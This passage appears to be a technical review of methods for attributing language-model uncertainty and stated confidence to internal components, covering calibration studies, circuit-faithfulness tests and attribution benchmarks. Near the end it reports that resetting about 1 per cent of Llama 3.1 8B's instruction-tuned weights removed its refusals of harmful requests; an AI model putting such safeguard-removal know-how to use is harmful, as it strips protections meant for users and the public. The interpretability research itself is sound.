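Part of the general pattern follows from how the score is calculated. The score compares the response's probability given the original word with an average over possible replacements, which include the original word. If the rest of the prompt gives that word a probability of q, the average is at least q times the response's probability given the original word, so the score can't exceed −ln q. For q = 0.99, the maximum is 0.01. A predictable word can't get a large positive score, however important the information it expresses, because the model could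 have inferred that information from the other words.

Shilpika and colleagues also replaced each word with its most likely alternatives and recorded the new responses. The responses varied more when the word had a large positive or negative score. This variation shows which words the response is sensitive to, but it differs from output entropy, because a model could give a different answer to each version of the prompt and be nearly certain every time. The study doesn't test whether either kind of entropy predicts correct answers.

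### Output entropy and the spread of the scores

The entropy formula can also measure how widely an attribution divides its scores. For scores s₁, s₂, …, each component's share is

aᵢ = |sᵢ| / Σⱼ |sⱼ|,

and the spread is −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ. It is easy to confuse with output entropy because both use the same formula and the same units.

Suppose a network has four possible tokens, and its components add only to the first token's logit. The table compares the output entropy with the spread of the scores for that logit.

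| Components | Final logits | Output entropy | Attribution spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adds 8 | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.009 | 0 |
| Four add 2 each | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.009 | 1.386 |
| One adds 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.918 | 0 |
| Four add 0.5 each | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.918 | 1.386 |

If four components add 2 each and we remove three of them, the output becomes much less certain, but the spread falls from 1.386 to zero. A wide spread may go with high confidence if many components independently support the same answer, so it is not a reliable sign of uncertainty.

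The same distinction matters for explanations of written reasoning. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split a model's reasoning into steps, delete them one at a time and measure how the log-probabilities of later steps change. They use a linear model to turn these changes into a score for each pair of steps. If a step's scores are concentrated on one earlier step, it depends mainly on that step. But the scores don't show whether the model was almost certain of what to write in the later step or was choosing between several continuations. Finding out would require the output entropy at each token.

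### Comparing attribution graphs directly

None of the studies in this section compares attribution graphs for high- and low-entropy predictions, which would be the most direct way to find out how often each kind of uncertainty occurs. Their measurements suggest that right and wrong answers often differ inside the network, but they don't show which components make an individual prediction uncertain.

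A fair comparison of confident and uncertain predictions would trace the same number of candidate output tokens for each. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* selects output tokens by their combined probability, so uncertain predictions would start with more output nodes and could have larger graphs for that reason alone. Detecting late scaling would also require separate scale scores or ablations.

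## Does stated confidence come from the same components as output entropy?

When a language model states 90 per cent confidence in an answer, "90" is a predicted token with its own logits and entropy. Attributing the entropy at that position would explain why the model's probability is concentrated on one number, but not why that number is high. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers, as in B = (4, 4, 0, 0), outputs one of them and then outputs "50" with a probability of 0.999. Output entropy is 0.783 nats at the answer but only about 0.01 at the number. Another model might give nearly all its probability to one answer and then split its probability evenly between "90" and "95". The entropy at the number would be about 0.69 nats, although both numbers express nearly the same confidence.

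*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty from confidence. It treats uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value to compare it with, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct, which can be checked against the facts. Output entropy measures spread, while a stated confidence is a claim about correctness.

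### An objective for the stated number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, ask a model a factual question and then ask how confident it is in its answer, from 0 to 99. Their attribution objective, the target-set logit difference (TSLD), is

TSLD = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30},

using the first token of each number. Like other logit differences, it ignores a shift common to every logit. Including the low numbers also helps to distinguish a real loss of confidence from general damage to the model, which could lower the logits of high numbers without raising those of low ones.

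However, TSLD doesn't determine which number the model outputs. In this toy version, 10 is the only low number and 90 is the only high one.

| Logits for 10, 50 and 90 | TSLD | Most likely number | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8, 4) | 4 | 50 | 50.7 |
| (0, 0, 4) | 4 | 90 | 87.9 |

The probability-weighted average number distinguishes the two cases, but using it as the objective would bring back the softmax and its flat regions. TSLD seems good enough in practice. When Zhao and colleagues replaced a model's wrong answers with the right ones, the change in TSLD correlated with the change in the stated number at 0.82 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.73 in Llama 3.2 3B.

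TSLD also depends on the scale of the logits, so an entropy neuron that shrinks them at this position could seem to reduce overconfidence even if the model still outputs the same number.

### Stored while answering or worked out when asked

An attribution of stated confidence also needs to cover the right token positions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or evaluates the answer while writing it, stores the result and retrieves it later. The paper also examines whether the stored result is just the answer's log-probability.

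Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The model answers a question and then picks a confidence class, such as "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. Its calibration error was 0.12, so its ratings were somewhat informative. The team intervened mainly at the line break just after the answer and at the final colon, where the model is about to state its confidence. The line break comes before the request for a rating, and the model can't attend to later tokens, so a confidence signal there can't be a response to the request.

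| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction for high or low confidence | Shifts the rating, most strongly at layers 21–25 | Shifts the rating, most strongly at layers 30–35 |
| Erase the answer, then restore one original activation | Restores part of the rating, most at layer 25 | Restores nearly all of it in late layers |
| Replace the activation with an average | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupts it after layer 30 |
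| Insert the activation from a question with a different rating | Moves the rating towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Does the same in later layers |

The same interventions had no effect at the token after the line break. The swaps are especially informative because they replace the activation with one from a different question. If the line break stored only the answer's content, the direction of the change shouldn't depend on how confident the model was about the other question.

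Blocking attention between positions suggested that the signal travels from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon. With a short prompt asking for a number from 0 to 9, the team stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer. This changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21 per cent. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

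These results are strong evidence that the model stores a confidence signal while answering, but weaker evidence that the signal takes one fixed route. The original prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, and blocking the direct connection between the two had no effect. Other tokens may have relayed the signal. Kumaran and colleagues call storage and retrieval the dominant mechanism, not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, though, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because its written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

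The stored signal doesn't seem to be a copy of the answer's log-probability. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained only 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38 per cent, though that second figure is uncertain because a later comparison puts it at about 75 per cent. Steering, restoring or averaging activations at the colon just before the answer didn't change the rating, even though that position produces the answer's first token. The 10 per cent doesn't measure how much entropy explains, because log-probabilities describe only the tokens the model chose, while entropy also depends on the alternatives.

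### The components behind overconfident numbers

Kumaran and colleagues identify positions and layers, while Zhao and colleagues look for the attention heads and MLPs that make the stated confidence too high. Zhao and colleagues take questions that Qwen2.5 3B or Llama 3.2 3B answered wrongly, replace the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, and keep the cases where this sharply lowers TSLD. They then apply integrated gradients to the connections between components, along a path between the two prompts' activations.

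In Qwen, the ten highest-scoring components were almost all MLPs in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. Eight of the ten for PopQA also appeared in the top ten for both MMLU and NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. Llama's list included two attention heads in its middle layers and several early MLPs. Ablating those early MLPs one at a time had no effect, so the attribution had overstated their individual importance. However, removing the whole circuit of the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, reduced TSLD by 74 to 79 per cent.

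A control experiment shows that these components don't detect whether an answer is right, even though they were found by replacing a wrong answer with the right one. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The table shows the replacements for this question and the average results over many questions.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in TSLD | Top-ten components shared with the original test |
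|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated words | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing the model's answer with a wrong one lowered its confidence almost as much as replacing it with the right one. The model generated neither replacement, so the components may respond to the probability the model assigned to the answer. That would connect stated confidence to the output probabilities, but the experiment doesn't test this. These components also can't be the whole mechanism, because when the team repeated the attribution on questions where the right answer raised confidence, the new top ten shared no components with the original list.

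To reduce overconfidence, the team changed the outputs of the top ten components at the position where the model states its confidence. They either replaced these outputs with their averages over prompts containing the right answers, or "steered" them by subtracting part of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The table gives the calibration error.

| | No intervention | Averages | Best steering strength |
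|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These interventions take place after the model has given its answer, so they cannot change its accuracy. If the model is overconfident, any intervention that lowers its stated confidence is likely to improve its calibration. The results show that the components influence stated confidence, but not that the calibration error originates in them.

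Steering can lower calibration error without making stated confidence more informative. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, also penalises failing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The model seems to have become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For comparison, a model that always stated 20 per cent confidence and was right 20 per cent of the time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.160.

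Zhao and colleagues compared their interventions with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. Platt scaling gave a lower calibration error in all four combinations they compared, but it needs labelled answers and cannot be used to explain how the network works. They present their interventions as evidence about the mechanism, not as the best way to calibrate a model.

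### Overlap with factual recall

If a model's confidence came from the process that retrieves the answer, confidence and retrieval should depend on the same components. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that this is largely true, but they measure an internal estimate instead of stated confidence. They sampled 32 answers to each question. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the share of correct answers from the network's last-layer activations at the end of the question, before the model answers.

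The team then erased the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and restored the network's original internal states one at a time. If restoring a state brought the right answer's probability halfway back, they expected the probe's estimate to come halfway back too. This rule explained more than 60 per cent of the variance for most questions. They also ablated whole attention and MLP layers in eight models. There the rule explained less of the variance, with a median of 33 per cent, but it did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

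Some overlap was almost inevitable, because the probe was trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, so damage to factual recall should affect both. Teplica and colleagues leave stated confidence for later research.

Zhao and colleagues compared stated confidence with recall in Qwen2.5 3B on PopQA by repeating their attribution on the same questions with the answer's logit as the objective. The two top-ten lists shared three components (a Jaccard similarity of 0.18), and the signed scores of the connections were almost unrelated (a cosine similarity of 0.004).

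Zhao and colleagues suggest that the internal estimate depends on recall while the stated number comes mostly from somewhere else. That fits both studies, but they used very different questions. In the restoration experiment, Teplica and colleagues excluded questions where the right answer had a probability of 0.05 or less, because there was too little correct recall to trace. Zhao and colleagues studied only wrong answers, so the stated number might depend more on recall when the model is right.

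### Doubt expressed in words

Models also express doubt without numbers, as in "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) find that a single direction in the residual stream at each layer can control how much doubt a model expresses in this way. They had another language model rate the doubt in each answer, then subtracted the average activation for questions with confident answers from the average for questions with hesitant ones. Adding this direction made answers more hesitant in all three models tested, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A direction found on TriviaQA also worked on other datasets.

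In Llama 3.1 8B, the doubt the model expressed was only moderately related to its semantic entropy. To bring the two closer, the team added more of the direction when semantic entropy was high and the wording was confident, since such answers were likely to be wrong.

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of expressed doubt with semantic entropy | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.38 → 0.69 | 0.05 → 0.34 |
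| Confident wrong answers | 23.3% → 19.0% | 40.2% → 26.2% | 33.7% → 21.6% |
| Confident wrong answers, using random directions | 23.3% → 20.1% | 35.2% after, from 40.2% | 33.7% → 28.8% |
| Correct answers | 71.3% → 70.6% | 50.7% → 47.7% | 23.5% → 21.0% |

On TriviaQA, random directions produced most of the reduction in confident wrong answers, but the doubt direction worked much better than random ones on the other two datasets. The correlation rose partly because the team used semantic entropy to set how much doubt to add.

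The initial correlation of 0.05 on PopQA may understate how closely expressed doubt and semantic entropy are related. Llama declined to answer 43 per cent of those questions. If all the sampled answers to a question are versions of "I don't know", they mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is low even though the model is expressing as much doubt as it can.

The experiments show that researchers can use this direction to adjust how much doubt a model expresses. They don't identify the heads or neurons that normally write along it, so they can't show whether the same components also affect output entropy.

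### One signal or several

The best evidence for a shared source comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They trained probes on the activations just before a model answered multiple-choice questions. The probes explained 39 per cent of the variance in stated confidence and 58 per cent in "calibrated confidence", presumably the answer's probability after a correction for miscalibration. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures come from one richer internal representation, through partly separate channels.

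The two measures have little in common, however. Calibrated confidence explained only about 12 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, 27 percentage points less than the activations did. An activation vector contains thousands of numbers, so it could also hold two separate signals.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a result that suggests accuracy and stated confidence are separate signals. In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction that best predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, which is typical of unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions. But one component can write along both directions, and accuracy isn't the same as entropy, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence and output entropy come from different components.

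The table shows what each study compared. None of them measured overlap between the components behind stated confidence and those behind output entropy.

| Comparison | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident numbers and answer logits (Zhao and colleagues) | Components | 3 of the top 10 shared |
| Estimated knowledge and accuracy (Teplica and colleagues) | Layers and token positions | Largely the same |
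| Stated confidence and answer log-probabilities (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues) | Measured values | Log-probabilities explain 10% of the variance |
| Stated and calibrated confidence (*Causal Evidence*) | Information in activations | Both present, mostly independent |
| Stated confidence and accuracy (Miao and Ungar) | Directions | Almost perpendicular |
| Expressed doubt and semantic entropy (Ji and colleagues) | Measured values | Correlation of 0.05 to 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B |

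Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues say their work addresses the computation upstream of entropy neurons. That connection is a hypothesis, because they didn't measure whether the stored signal affects those neurons.

No attention block follows the last MLP, so other positions can't read what it writes. Entropy neurons in the last layer can therefore flatten the distribution over answers without changing the stored confidence signal. They can still affect the stated confidence if the flatter distribution leads the model to sample a different answer. Any other shared cause of output entropy and stated confidence must be earlier in the network, for example in a component that both activates entropy neurons and contributes to the stored signal.

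Entropy neurons could also act when the model states its confidence. The last MLP is among Zhao and colleagues' top ten components in both 3B models, and it ranks first or second in Qwen on every dataset. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in the last MLP of other models. But an MLP contains thousands of neurons, and those that favour high numbers may not be the ones that rescale the logits. Researchers could test this by scoring individual neurons on the same questions, using entropy at the answer and TSLD at the stated number.

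## How can an attribution of uncertainty be tested?

An attribution ranks components by their scores. The usual test keeps the top components, called the circuit, replaces the activations of all the others and measures how much of the network's behaviour survives. Suppose m measures the behaviour, M is the whole network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. The circuit's faithfulness is

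[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

It is 1 if the circuit reproduces the network's value of m, and 0 if it does no better than replacing everything. The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the network, M∖C:

[m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

A circuit is complete if this share is close to 0. (This kind of completeness has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

A circuit can pass the test of faithfulness but fail the test of completeness. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce an answer, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But it isn't complete, because the other head still produces the answer when the first is removed.

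### What the standard benchmark measures

Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. It tests faithfulness on 12 combinations of model and task, including arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which of two people received an object. Each prompt has a counterfactual, a similar prompt with a different right answer, which supplies the replacement activations. As Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Matryoshka Attribution*, the benchmark measures behaviour by the logit difference

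m = logit of the prompt's answer − logit of the counterfactual's answer.

It calculates faithfulness for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the components. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A random ranking of components scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 once the circuit includes more than half the components.

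Faithfulness measured by logit difference compares a circuit's logits for two answers but ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the network's logits are (4, 0, 4, 0), where the first token is the right answer and the second is the answer to the counterfactual input. The network gives the first and third tokens equal probability, and its output entropy is 0.783 nats. A circuit with logits (4, 0, 0, 0) has the same logit difference, so its faithfulness is 1. But its entropy is only 0.262 nats, because it doesn't reproduce the third token's high logit, which made the network uncertain.

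### Replacing the logit difference with entropy

An obvious alternative is to use output entropy as m:

[H(C) − H(∅)] / [H(M) − H(∅)].

This is a proposal, not an established test, and it needs several safeguards.

The faithfulness score can be meaningless when its denominator, the difference in entropy between the two prompts, is close to zero. This can happen when swapping two names in a prompt reverses the logit difference but barely changes the entropy. If the two prompts have entropies of 0.009 and 0.012 nats and the circuit has an entropy of 0.018, its faithfulness is −2, although its entropy is within 0.01 nats of the right value. The benchmark averages these ratios over prompts, so one such case could outweigh many others. It would be better to choose pairs of prompts with clearly different entropies and to report the gap H(C) − H(M) in nats as well.

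A circuit can also match the network's entropy for the wrong reason. It may have swapped one answer for another, or the replacements may have damaged the network. Damage often flattens the output, so a damaged network can easily resemble an uncertain one. The table shows four possible circuits for the network with logits (4, 0, 4, 0), when the counterfactual prompt gives (0, 8, 0, 0). The last column is the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the network's.

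| Circuit's logits | Logit-difference faithfulness | Entropy faithfulness | Top token is one of the network's two | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 4, 0), correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), rival missing | 1.00 | 0.33 | Yes | 1.31 |
| (0, 4, 0, 4), answers swapped | 0.33 | 1.00 | No | 3.86 |
| (2.33, 0, 0, 0), damaged | 0.86 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.66 |

Checking the top token detects the swapped answers but not the damaged circuit. Only the KL divergence, which compares the full distributions, separates the correct circuit from all three others. The entropy gap is still useful because the KL divergence doesn't show whether a circuit is overconfident or underconfident.

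Comparing the circuit with random groups of components helps to detect whether removing it raises entropy only by damaging the network. Each group should have as many components as the circuit, preferably from the same layers and with similar activations. If removing these groups raises entropy as much as removing the circuit does, the increase is weak evidence that the circuit has a specific role in uncertainty. Damage is a less likely explanation when ablation lowers entropy without changing the top token, which is one reason the ablations of entropy neurons are fairly convincing.

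The result of a test also depends on what replaces the original activations. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that gradient methods that did well with counterfactual activations did much worse with zeros. If the replacements are averages, a circuit could leave out the entropy neurons and still have nearly the right entropy on typical prompts.

### Tests of scores for input features

Damage also complicates tests of attributions to pixels and table columns. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, propose five criteria for judging attributions of uncertainty, assessed with eight measures in total. They tried these on a network that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements and another that recognises handwritten digits.

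The study uses the single-feature part of Bley and colleagues' covariance method, and gets repeated predictions by switching off random neurons or weights. It therefore doesn't cover UA-Backprop or entropy-based Shapley values. It compares different ways of attributing the individual predictions, including integrated gradients, LRP, a sampling version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input.

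The table shows some of the results for wine with random weights switched off. Two further measures use cosine similarity instead of rank correlation.

| Criterion | Measure | Better | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Uncertainty as the highest-scoring features are replaced | Lower | 0.891 | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| Consistency | Rank correlation between repeated attributions | Higher | 0.975 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
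| Continuity | Change in scores after a small change in the input | Lower | 35.3 | 4.9 | 172.8 |
| Compactness | Spread of the scores | Lower | 1.624 | 2.375 | 2.357 |
| Conveyance | Rise in a feature's rank when it takes an extreme value | Higher | 0.695 | −0.501 | −2.011 |
| Conveyance | Rank correlation with a linear estimate | Higher | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.119 |

Schiller and colleagues included SHAP and LIME partly to test the measures themselves. Both methods rely on random sampling, which breaks the assumptions behind the covariance method, so a good measure should give them poor scores. Most measures did, but SHAP scored best on continuity.

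The correctness measure hardly penalised them either. SHAP's feature rankings varied almost at random between runs, yet its result was only about 6 per cent worse than integrated gradients'. This is worrying because most earlier studies of uncertainty attribution relied on this kind of test. Schiller and colleagues explain that replacing features can add uncertainty as well as remove it, because the resulting inputs may be unlike the training data.

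The measures were also unreliable on handwritten digits. When the team inverted patches of an image, the altered pixels should have become more important sources of uncertainty, but every method ranked them lower. Either the attributions or the test could be at fault. The correctness measure ranked the methods fairly consistently from one wine to another (0.845, where 1 is perfect agreement), but not from one digit to another (0.261).

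The two conveyance measures were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of conveyance, though one might just be a poor measure. The linear estimate is a questionable standard for explaining entropy, because a method could match it perfectly and still be wrong near a tie, where slopes are unreliable.

The idea behind conveyance could still be useful for neurons. Researchers could raise the activation of a known entropy neuron and check whether its attribution score changes accordingly. An attribution method that freezes the final normalisation should fail this test.

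### What complete scores can't show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues published a theorem in 2024 that limits what some attributions can show, however carefully researchers test them. It covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that are both complete (their scores add up) and linear. In a linear method, if the objective is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. According to Arora, Acharya and colleagues, the theorem shows that a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to changes near the current input.

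For example, changing the logits from (0, 4, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 0, 0) raises entropy from 0.262 to 0.783 nats. Only the first logit has changed, so every complete method gives it a score of +0.521. But entropy has just passed its peak, and raising that logit further would lower entropy. The positive score therefore doesn't show that a further increase would make the model less certain.

The score of +0.521 still correctly predicts what would happen if the logit returned to 0. It fails only as a guide to small changes. The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail in this way, though not necessarily on every network. This possibility is a good reason to test the particular change that an explanation is supposed to predict.

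### Learning a ranking

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend methods that directly optimise the task of interest. Matryoshka Attribution does this by learning which components to keep in order to minimise a chosen loss. Each component i starts with a score sᵢ of zero. At every training step, the method randomly picks a budget k, the number of components to keep, and gives each component a weight

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c),

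where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It chooses c so that the weights add up to k. Each component's activation is then a mixture of its normal value, with weight αᵢ, and its value on the counterfactual prompt, with weight 1 − αᵢ. The method calculates the loss and adjusts the scores to reduce it.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so each circuit contains the circuits found with smaller budgets.

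On average, the first training step gives a version of integrated gradients, but further training can move the scores away from it. Only the order of the scores matters, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The scores are therefore neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues report that the method leads the benchmark's official ranking. Its average score is 5.6 when the components are connections between parts of the model, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The next table gives the team's validation results for whole attention heads and MLPs. Compactness measures how often the circuit still favors the right answer, with more weight on small circuits.

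| Method | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.46 | 0.15 |

Matryoshka Attribution has a large lead on the benchmark score but hardly any on compactness. Its main advantage over integrated gradients is therefore that its circuits have larger logit differences, not that they give the right answer more often. This is a problem for explaining confidence, because the benchmark can reward a circuit that is far more confident than the network. Suppose the whole network has a logit difference of 3 on a prompt and −3 on its counterfactual. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 then has a logit difference of −3 + 2 × 6 = 9, which raises the odds in favour of the right answer from about 20 to 1 to about 8,100 to 1.

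The results also show that good estimates of individual effects needn't produce a good circuit, since components that have little effect individually may have a large effect together. RelP's scores had closely matched exact patching in GPT-2 Large, but on the benchmark's two-name task in GPT-2 Small its ranking did no better than a random one. Exact patching could also give a poor ranking on this task. Replacing one component at a time in the normal network gave a ranking that scored 1.55, but restoring one at a time in a network where all the others had counterfactual activations gave one that scored only 0.33.

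The choice of loss strongly affects how confident the circuits are. In a comparison on ten tasks, training on the logit difference gave an average benchmark score of 1.67, while training on KL divergence, presumably measured from the whole network's output, gave 0.98. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases. The KL result counts as much worse on the benchmark, but it is probably better for explaining confidence, because a score near 1 means that the circuits' logit differences are about as large as the network's.

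Arora, Acharya and colleagues try five losses, but output entropy isn't one of them. Cross-entropy is, but it measures the probability of the right answer, not the spread of the distribution. Their method could use an entropy loss, but minimising entropy itself would be a mistake because it would select the components that make the network most confident. A better loss would be the squared difference between the circuit's entropy and the network's, combined with the KL divergence so that the circuit also keeps the right answers.

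Such a ranking would show which components are needed to reproduce the network's uncertainty across a set of prompts, but determining whether each one raises or lowers entropy would still require ablations.

The method can also use outcomes that have no gradient, such as a judge's rating of a written answer. One experiment used it to find which weight changes during instruction tuning cause Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests. Resetting 1 per cent of the weights to their values before tuning raised the model's score on a test of harmful answers from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 69 per cent. With a reward based on calibration, the method might also find the changes that make tuned models overconfident.

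### Dependence on the analyst's settings

A circuit also depends on choices researchers make before testing it. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, studied one of these, the thresholds for pruning an attribution graph. One setting might keep the nodes that account for 60 per cent of the influence and the edges that account for 99 per cent, while another might use 90 and 95 per cent.

Parekh pruned the graph for each prompt in nine ways, using 50 short factual prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Llama 3.2 1B. On average, two versions of the same graph shared only about a third of their combined edges (0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama). A published graph could therefore look very different under other reasonable pruning thresholds.

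Parekh proposes keeping only the edges that appear under every setting. This consensus graph had about one-fortieth as many edges as all the versions combined, but kept 81 per cent of the original graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89 per cent in Llama.

To test whether the consensus nodes matter, Parekh copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Copying every node that appeared in any version gave a shift of 34.2. The consensus nodes clearly affect the answer, although an edge's stability correlated only weakly with the effect of ablating it (0.29).

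These results don't show that the consensus graph explains confidence. Parekh reports that its KL divergence is 400 times lower than that of a graph made up of the same number of the most influential edges. But this figure is calculated from how each graph divides its influence among the output tokens, not from the probabilities the model gives them. A graph could match these shares without reproducing any of the model's uncertainty.

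Stable edges can also share an error, because all the versions come from a single attribution run. That run freezes the final normalisation, so every version could miss the same entropy neurons at any pruning threshold. To check an explanation of uncertainty, researchers would also need to vary the objective, the output tokens, the baseline and the treatment of normalisation.
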